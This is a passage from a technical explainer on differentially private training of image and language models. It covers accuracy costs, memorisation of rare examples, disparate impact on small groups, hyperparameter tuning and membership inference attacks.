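| SVHN | 31.0% | 10 | 63 | 316 |
| SVHN | 83.7% | 50 | 500 | over 500 |

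At ten non-private shots, the multipliers for the two datasets are similar. Both are about 6 at ε = 8, and they are 24 and 32 at ε = 1. But with ten shots, a non-private model reaches 84% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and only 31% on SVHN. SVHN needs so many examples for private training partly because it needs many even without privacy.

The multipliers also change with the size of the training set. At ε = 8, private training on CIFAR-100 needs only 2.5 times as many shots to match the accuracy of non-private training with 100 shots, because the non-private model has almost stopped improving by then. On SVHN, matching non-private training with 50 shots takes ten times as many. The averages Tobaben and colleagues report are therefore a guide for very small datasets but a poor guide for larger ones.

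More data helps because it puts more examples behind each shared pattern, while the noise still has to hide only one example's contribution.

### Transfer difficulty

How well private fine-tuning works with a given number of examples depends on the task. With 100 shots per class, the best private model passed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, using 2% of the full training set. On SVHN, which also has ten classes, 100 shots per class gave 23.5% even at the looser privacy budget of ε = 2, while non-private training reached about 91%.

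Transfer difficulty explains much of this contrast. When transfer is difficult, the model has to learn new features from the private data, and the noise can hide the small, varied gradients needed to learn them.

Each VTAB-1k task has 1,000 training images, so the tasks can be compared at a fixed dataset size. The table gives test accuracies, in percent, for the ResNet-50 with FiLM adapters, but the transfer difficulties come from ViT-B.

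| Task | Classes | Transfer difficulty | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 92.1 | 95.0 |
| Species of flower (Flowers102) | 102 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 89.3 | 98.7 |
| Number of objects in a scene (CLEVR-count) | 8 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Position of a shape (dSprites-loc) | 16 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 64.0 |

At ε = 8, private training lowered accuracy by 9 points on the flower dataset, 35 on counting objects and 55 on locating a shape, where the private model barely beat guessing. But at ε = 1, the private model did far worse on the flowers than on the satellite images, although both datasets transfer easily. The flower dataset has about ten images per class and the satellite dataset about a hundred. Easy transfer evidently doesn't help when each class has too few examples to stand out from the added noise.

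Transfer difficulty is also a rough measure because, as Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the network and training settings as well as the task.

### Why rare cases may need memorising

Average accuracy does not show which examples a private model gets wrong. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman argues that many of them are rare cases, and that no method can get these right without memorising.

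Suppose a training set of 10,000 animal photographs contains 1,000 that resemble no other photograph in the set. Of these, 500 are oddities that will never recur. Each of the other 500 belongs to a different small group, such as owls photographed from below, that makes up one in 10,000 of all photographs. If the model classifies such a group correctly only when it has memorised the one training example, memorising all 1,000 photographs adds 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points, to test accuracy. Memorising the oddities does no harm. The learner can't memorise only the useful photographs, because a single photograph doesn't show how common its group is.

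The general result puts a price on each rare example that a model fails to fit. Let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen group. Given that a group has appeared exactly once among n examples, its expected frequency is

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Each one-off example the model gets wrong adds at least τ to the gap between its expected test error and the best achievable error. The size of τ depends on whether the data have a long tail, meaning that a substantial share of examples come from groups with a frequency of around 1/n. If almost every one-off example were a true outlier, τ would be negligible.

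Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common group's frequency proportional to 1/i, as in Zipf's law for word frequencies. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/n. Getting them all wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally likely classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so the increase is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

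A model has to memorise some wrong labels for the same reason. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the best policy is to fit that label, even though this sometimes means memorising a mistake. Wrong labels in a well-represented group don't need memorising, because the other examples show the correct label.

Feldman measures memorisation of an example by how much training on it raises the model's chance of getting it right. Much as in the replacement argument, the average of this quantity is the expected gap between training and test accuracy. A method that closes the gap therefore removes memorisation on average, including any that would have helped with rare cases.

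Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise any one example. Under the Gaussian bound, the limit is about 11 points at ε = 1 and 60 points at ε = 8. In the Zipf example, the model would guess a one-off example's label correctly 10% of the time without having seen it, so at ε = 1 it can get at most 21% of such examples right. Because it gets at least 79% of them wrong, it must lose at least 0.79 × 8, or about 6 points of test accuracy. At ε = 8, it must lose at least 2.4 points.

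These figures are based on the assumption that the other groups provide no information about a rare group's label, which is probably too pessimistic for fine-tuning. A pretrained network may already represent an owl seen from below much like other owls, in which case it doesn't need to memorise that group's label.

### Evidence from removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This let them estimate memorisation without retraining the network many times for every example, which measuring it directly would require.

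On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included ambiguous and mislabelled images as well as unusual ones.

They also looked for pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on one particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, or almost 9% of the test set. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had a large effect. Removing all the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 45.4% on the affected test images and from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the affected images, as the long-tail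 argument predicts.

Part of this benefit is an artefact of the benchmark, since CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicate photographs, and memorising one copy helps a model classify the other. Most of the pairs with the strongest effects were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and these mostly showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

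The networks had no pretraining, so the experiments do not show how much memorisation a fine-tuned model needs. The features seem to matter a great deal. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a fully trained network, keeping its features fixed, the number of training images with a score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. But the network had learned those features from the same images, so the memorisation had probably moved into them. Public pretraining could have a similar effect without using the private data, but only for rare cases that the public data cover.

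### Unequal losses across groups

If private models do worst on rare cases, they may lose the most accuracy on people who belong to small groups. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this effect with MNIST digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. A model trained without privacy classified 97% of new 8s and 99% of new 2s correctly. A model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 classified 98% of the 2s correctly but only 77% of the 8s.

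Overall accuracy can hide such a loss. If 8s were as rare among new images as in this training set, the 20-point drop would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Clipping reduced the influence of their large gradients, and the noise then hid much of what was left. With both, the average gradient for 8s was still ten times as large as for the common digits after 60 epochs, which suggests the model was far from having learned them. Further training did not close the gap.

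Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same tendency in pretrained networks. They fine-tuned one to predict gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Another network, trained privately at ε = 4.67 to classify animals and plants, was almost as accurate as an ordinarily trained one on the large classes but much less accurate on most of the small ones. The reptile class had few images but good accuracy under both methods, so class size is not the only factor.

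The batches in these experiments were small by current standards, with only 32 images for the animals and plants. Larger batches narrowed the difference in accuracy between digits but also raised ε, because the noise multiplier stayed the same. Modern settings might therefore reduce the inequality, but a group with few examples would still contribute a weaker signal relative to the noise.

### Sampling small groups more often

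A developer can counteract these losses by sampling examples from small groups more often. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had warned that ordinary oversampling invalidates the privacy calculation. Kulynych and colleagues solved this by giving each group its own sampling rate and basing the privacy calculation on the highest rate.

Oversampling a small group often fails in ordinary training because an overparameterised model fits every training example, regardless of how often each one appears. The group's training accuracy is already perfect, and only its accuracy on new examples is poor. Under private training, the group's training accuracy is low too, and oversampling can raise it. Because differential privacy limits the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, accuracy on new members of the group must also rise when ε is small enough.

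On the CelebA photographs, with ε between 2 and 12, oversampling reduced the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points but lowered average accuracy by about 8 points. That is a good tradeoff if accuracy on the worst group matters.

The method needs much more noise when a group is very small. Suppose one of two groups makes up 1% of the data and the developer wants equal numbers from both in an average batch. Each member of the small group must be sampled at 50 times the usual rate. Since ε grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, keeping the same privacy guarantee requires about 50 times as much noise. Kulynych and colleagues give a similar reason for the large drop in overall accuracy when they tried the method on photographs of animals and plants. The method also requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to.

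### Facts in language models

For a language model, a rare case can be a fact that appears in only a few documents. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics and 231 on science topics, all newer than the model's pretraining data. They then had the model write these articles from their titles. Another language model split the output into individual claims and checked each one against the original article. The table shows the average percentage of correct claims.

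| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, ε = ∞ | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination (false statements by the model). This is true in comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. But at ε = 8 the model was about as accurate on AI topics as GPT-J without any fine-tuning, and slightly more accurate than a model fine-tuned only on older articles. The simplest explanation is that private training failed to teach the model the new facts, so the model filled its articles with guesses. Private training did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

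Human readers found a larger difference in a sample of 30 topics. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the claims by the non-private model and 32% of those by the private model at ε = 16.

On science topics at ε = 16, the private model often had lower (better) average perplexity than the non-private one but got fewer facts right. One likely reason is that perplexity averages over every token, and only a few tokens in an article carry its facts. A developer who compared the two models by perplexity alone could easily choose the less accurate one.

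Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, one appearance per epoch was enough. At ε = 30, the model needed 60 appearances per epoch, and few facts in a real fine-tuning set recur that often. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per epoch.

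### When privacy can be nearly free

Some theoretical work reaches a more optimistic conclusion. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* studies a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training changes only the second. With n examples of d features each, it proves that private gradient descent has a test loss close to that of ordinary gradient descent. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the difference is at most

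d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^1.5).

The sum is small if n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^1.5, and ε is much larger than d/n. Privacy then barely reduces accuracy, even at a strict privacy budget. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, although the proof requires at least on the order of n² weights.

Private training loses little accuracy here because there are more examples than the task needs. In this model, ordinary training learns about as much as it can from a number of examples proportional to d, and more examples barely reduce its test error until n is far larger. But the surplus examples help private training overcome the noise, whereas extra weights neither help nor hurt. In an experiment on MNIST, private test accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 weights and then stayed level up to about ten million.

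The bound is loose at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features, 100,000 examples and ε = 1, its three terms are 0.1, 0.32 and 0.32, while a model that always outputs zero has a loss of order 1. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the privacy penalty shrinks than for how large it is in a particular case.

Private fine-tuning shows the same pattern when more data barely improves non-private accuracy. On CIFAR-100, going from 100 to 500 shots barely changed non-private accuracy but raised private accuracy at ε = 1 to almost the same level. On SVHN, even 500 shots were far too few to provide surplus data.

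Performance on long-tailed data may never level off in this way, because each new batch of examples brings groups that the model has not seen. *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* leaves open whether private training can improve as quickly as ordinary training when n approaches the end of the level stretch and ordinary training starts to improve sharply again. More data can also eliminate the accuracy loss from privacy on common patterns long before it does so on rare ones, since extra examples help with a rare group only if some of them belong to it.

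## What can the training accuracy of a private model tell its developer?

When a private model's training and test accuracy are close, its training accuracy is a good estimate of its accuracy on new examples from the same source. Training accuracy also helps the developer see where the model can improve. If a model has 20% training error and its test accuracy is one point below its training accuracy, closing that gap can add only one point of test accuracy, but fitting the training set better can add up to 20. A small gap is much weaker evidence that the model protects its training data.

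### Tuning for a better fit

De and colleagues based their tuning strategy on this observation. They looked for methods that help ordinary training reach high training accuracy in fewer steps, expecting the same methods to raise test accuracy in private training. They also removed methods that lower training accuracy. When they privately trained a network on ImageNet from random weights, they dropped weight decay, dropout, label smoothing (which discourages full confidence in any label) and stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training).

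Larger batches also improved the fit, and about two thirds of the gain in training accuracy carried over to new images.

In ordinary training, data augmentation replaces an image with one randomly cropped or mirrored copy each time the image is drawn. Doing the same in private training lowered both training and validation accuracy. De and colleagues believe this is because an image's gradient then depends on which copy is used, and this extra randomness means that training needs more steps.

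Averaging the gradients of several copies of an image reduces their randomness. If the gradients vary independently around a common mean, averaging 16 of them cuts the variance to a sixteenth. The averaging has to come before clipping, so that one image can move the sum by at most C. If DP-SGD clipped the 16 gradients separately, one image could move the sum by up to 16C, and the same privacy guarantee would need 16 times as much noise. Accuracy kept improving as De and colleagues raised the number of copies from 2 to 32.

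A developer who fine-tunes a model also chooses which layers to train. In *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022) repeated De and colleagues' fine-tuning but trained only the first and last layers. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, this gave a test accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for training every layer and 73.9% for training the last layer alone. At ε = 8, training the first and last layers beat training every layer by only 0.3 percentage points.

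### Why weight decay can help

*Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021) seems to contradict the advice to drop weight decay. Anil, Kumar and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million weights, with differential privacy and found that high accuracy required much stronger weight decay than usual. The best of their 30 trials used the highest weight decay they allowed.

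Their explanation concerns the size of the gradients, not overfitting. Many of BERT's layers feed into a normalisation step that rescales their output to a standard size. Doubling the weights of such a layer leaves the model's output unchanged but halves the gradient, because a given change in the weights is now half as large relative to them. DP-SGD's noise tends to make the weights larger over time, so the gradients shrink and learning slows. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. It helped the model fit its training data, which is the aim of De and colleagues' strategy.

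The normalisation argument may be incomplete, since De and colleagues' networks also had normalisation layers and did worse with weight decay. De and colleagues used plain DP-SGD, while Anil and colleagues used a private version of Adam.

Weight decay may matter less in fine-tuning. *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that changing it had almost no effect when private training started from a pretrained BERT, probably because the weights were more stable than in training from scratch.

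### Choosing the clipping norm and batch size

Ponomareva and colleagues suggest first training without noise to find the smallest clipping norm C that lowers accuracy only slightly, then adding the noise and tuning the learning rate. They recommend using as large a batch size and as many epochs as the computing budget allows.

More recent experiments suggest that this advice works less well on hard tasks. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers for a fixed number of epochs and varied the clipping norm, batch size and learning rate together. They recommend tuning all three jointly for each task, with these starting points:

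| Situation | Clipping norm | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter privacy | Larger | Smaller |
| Weaker pretrained model or harder dataset | Larger | – |
| Stronger pretrained model or easier dataset | Smaller | – |
| Few epochs | – | Avoid large batches |
| Many epochs | – | Large batches become workable |

A larger clipping norm C adds more noise, but it surprisingly helps under tight privacy. Rehn and colleagues explain this by which examples lose most from clipping. At C = 1, clipping leaves an easy example's gradient of length 0.5 unchanged but shrinks a hard example's gradient of length 10 to a tenth of its length. More examples stay hard under strong noise, and a small C removes much of what the model could learn from them. Raising C improved accuracy on the hard classes and slightly reduced it on the easy ones. A search for the best C without noise misses this effect because fewer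 examples stay hard.

The batch-size advice follows from the fixed number of epochs. Each example contributes equally often at any batch size, so batch sizes can be compared by the total noise over the run, σ√T. Under tight privacy, this total hardly changed over a wide range of batch sizes, while larger batches left fewer steps for learning. On CIFAR-100, good accuracy required at least about 20 steps. De and colleagues found that larger batches kept helping, but they trained those runs for more epochs.

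These recommendations come mostly from experiments that trained adapters and the last layer. When Rehn and colleagues trained all the weights of larger models, both easy and hard tasks needed a large clipping norm.

A low training accuracy may also be due to chance. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that private fine-tuning was unstable, with results that varied substantially between runs, and that it often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training. It makes sense to repeat a disappointing run before changing the model.

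### When a held-out set is still needed

Tobaben and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, training accuracy indicated test accuracy at every number of shots. This is useful when data are scarce. With 100 images, holding out 30 leaves only 70 for training, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 30 images has a standard error of about 7 points. The same accuracy measured on all 100 training images has a standard error of about 4 points, and the developer doesn't have to hold out any images.

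At ε = 8 with few shots, the gap between training and test accuracy is wide again. Training accuracy then overestimates test accuracy, and a change that raises training accuracy may not help on new images. The developer therefore needs held-out examples, even though they are hard to spare.

A private model's training accuracy may not predict its accuracy on data from a different source. Suppose a hospital privately fine-tunes a model on images from one scanner. Training and test accuracy might both be 90%, yet accuracy could fall to 70% on images from another scanner. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any one image, but the model can still rely on visual features that all the first scanner's images share. The hospital would need labelled images from the second scanner to detect the drop.

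The developer should also check accuracy for each class, to catch models like the retinopathy classifiers that simply chose the most common one.

### Tuning uses up privacy too

A developer who picks settings by their accuracy on private data can leak information about those data through the choice. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work by Papernot and Steinke showing that the settings chosen for a small classifier can reveal outliers in its training set if the trial models are not private. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning on similar public data where possible. Otherwise, they recommend training every trial model privately and reporting two privacy guarantees, one for the final run and a weaker one that includes the tuning.

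Suppose a developer runs 20 trials and a final training run, each with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Adding the budgets gives ε = 21. If each run behaves like a Gaussian mechanism, μ grows with the square root of the number of runs, from 0.27 for one run to about 1.23 for all 21, which corresponds to ε of about 5.6 at the same δ. Neither figure includes what the trials' validation scores reveal.

Papernot and Steinke found a method with a smaller privacy loss, in which the developer draws the number of trials at random and releases only the best model. The privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the expected number of trials. However, Ponomareva and colleagues note that this result doesn't cover searches that use earlier trials to choose later ones, as Tobaben and colleagues' search did.

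*DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on private fine-tuning of language models, counts the privacy used by tuning when it compares methods. If a competing method needs its privacy settings tuned, its training run gets a budget of only ε/3, so that the total stays near ε. Because ε is roughly inversely proportional to the noise level σ, that run needs about three times as much noise as it would with the full budget.

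A developer can also avoid the search. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes a method that uses noisy measurements of the loss to adjust the learning rate during training. The method also uses automatic clipping, which is equivalent to a very small clipping norm. Rehn and colleagues found that automatic clipping worked about as well as a tuned norm on easier tasks, but clearly worse on harder tasks under tight privacy.

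Publishing the training accuracy also reveals a little about the data. For a fixed model, adding or removing one record changes the number of correct answers by at most one, so the developer can protect the count by adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε′, where ε′ is the extra privacy budget. At ε′ = 0.1, the noise changes the count by about ten on average, which is 0.1 percentage points of accuracy with 10,000 records and 10 points with 100.

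### A large gap means the model leaks

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved a direct link between the gap and membership inference. In membership inference, an attacker receives an example that is equally likely to come from the training set or to be new, and has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is the share of training examples they call members minus the share of new examples they call members.

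The simplest membership inference attack is to guess that an example was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attack's true positive rate is the training accuracy and its false positive rate is the test accuracy, so its advantage, the difference between the two, equals the generalisation gap.

For a model with 100% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, the advantage is 30 points. The attack still isn't very reliable, because only 100 of every 170 "member" guesses (59%) are right. But it needs only the model's predicted class and the true label, and better attacks may reveal more about which examples were in the training data.

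The developer can also use this link to check for mistakes. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian bound on the average gap is about 11 points. If repeated runs have an average gap of 20 points, there is probably an error in the code or the privacy calculation. De and colleagues checked their implementation with attacks based on the gap and observed gaps within the theoretical limits.

### A small gap does not mean the model is private

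The gap between training and test accuracy is an average, so it can be small even when a few people are badly exposed. Suppose a model memorises 10 of its 10,000 training records and treats the rest like new examples. Memorising those 10 raises training accuracy by only 10/10,000, or 0.1 percentage points, even if the model would otherwise get them all wrong. With 10,000 test examples and 90% accuracy, the standard error of test accuracy alone is 0.3 points, so the developer would not notice the increase. An attacker who targeted those 10 people might still identify every one of them.

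A model can reveal information about its training data even when its training and test accuracy are equal. Suppose training on a photograph raises the model's confidence in the correct label from 70% to 99%. The prediction is right either way, so accuracy doesn't change, but an attacker who sees the confidence can use the higher value as evidence that the photograph was in the training data.

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, demonstrated such leaks in models that were trained without privacy and had little or no overfitting. They looked for unusual records, trained reference models without them, and tested whether the target model's confidence on those records was unusual compared with the reference models'. Among 20,000 MNIST images, they found 16 whose presence in the training data they could infer with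 93% precision in about 74% of the models. On a set of cancer patients' records, the attack reached 89% precision but worked in only 3.2% of the models. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, did not reliably remove the risk, and one image remained identifiable with 100% precision in 34% of the models.

Yeom and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with a malicious training program. For each training example, the program uses a secret key to create extra inputs with random-looking labels, and trains the model on those too. The model performs normally on ordinary data, so the gap between training and test accuracy barely changes. But anyone with the key can recreate the extra inputs for a person's record and check whether the model predicts their labels. With ten classes and five extra inputs per record, a record outside the training set would pass by chance about once in 100,000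 times. Few developers face such sabotage, but the example shows that a small gap does not, in general, prove that a model is private.

The gap between training and test accuracy is still a useful warning of vulnerability to membership inference attacks. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares over 1,000 models and finds that the gap was the main factor in how well attacks worked, though attack success varied by up to a factor of ten among models with the same gap. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that examples far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable, even in models that are not overfitted.

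A model can also memorise information that its task never uses. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned language models on medical reports in which patients' names appeared only in the input text, and could still extract names from the models. Task accuracy doesn't measure this kind of leak.

Running a membership inference attack is more informative than measuring the gap between training and test accuracy, but the attack's results can also be averages. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that researchers often report results across many examples because measuring each example's risk reliably requires training too many models.

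### Attacks on few-shot image models

Tobaben and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 models that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They trained 256 similar models, called shadow models, to learn how a model's loss on an image depends on whether the image was in its training set. They then measured how many training images the attack identified while mislabeling only a small share of other images as training images.

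With ten shots per class, the attack identified 82.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the model was trained without differential privacy, and 0.3% when it was trained with DP-SGD at ε = 2. In a training set of 1,000 images, that is about 822 images compared with 3.

Only the last layer of the non-private model was trained, while the private model's FiLM adapters were trained too. Without privacy, models with FiLM were consistently less vulnerable than those with only the last layer trained, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the adapters rather than from privacy. Under DP-SGD, training the adapters made little or no difference to vulnerability.

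The 0.3% also comes from one attack. A better one might find more, but the privacy guarantee limits how much more. With ε = 2 and δ = 0.001, an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate can identify a given member with probability at most e² × 0.1% + 0.1%, or about 0.8%.
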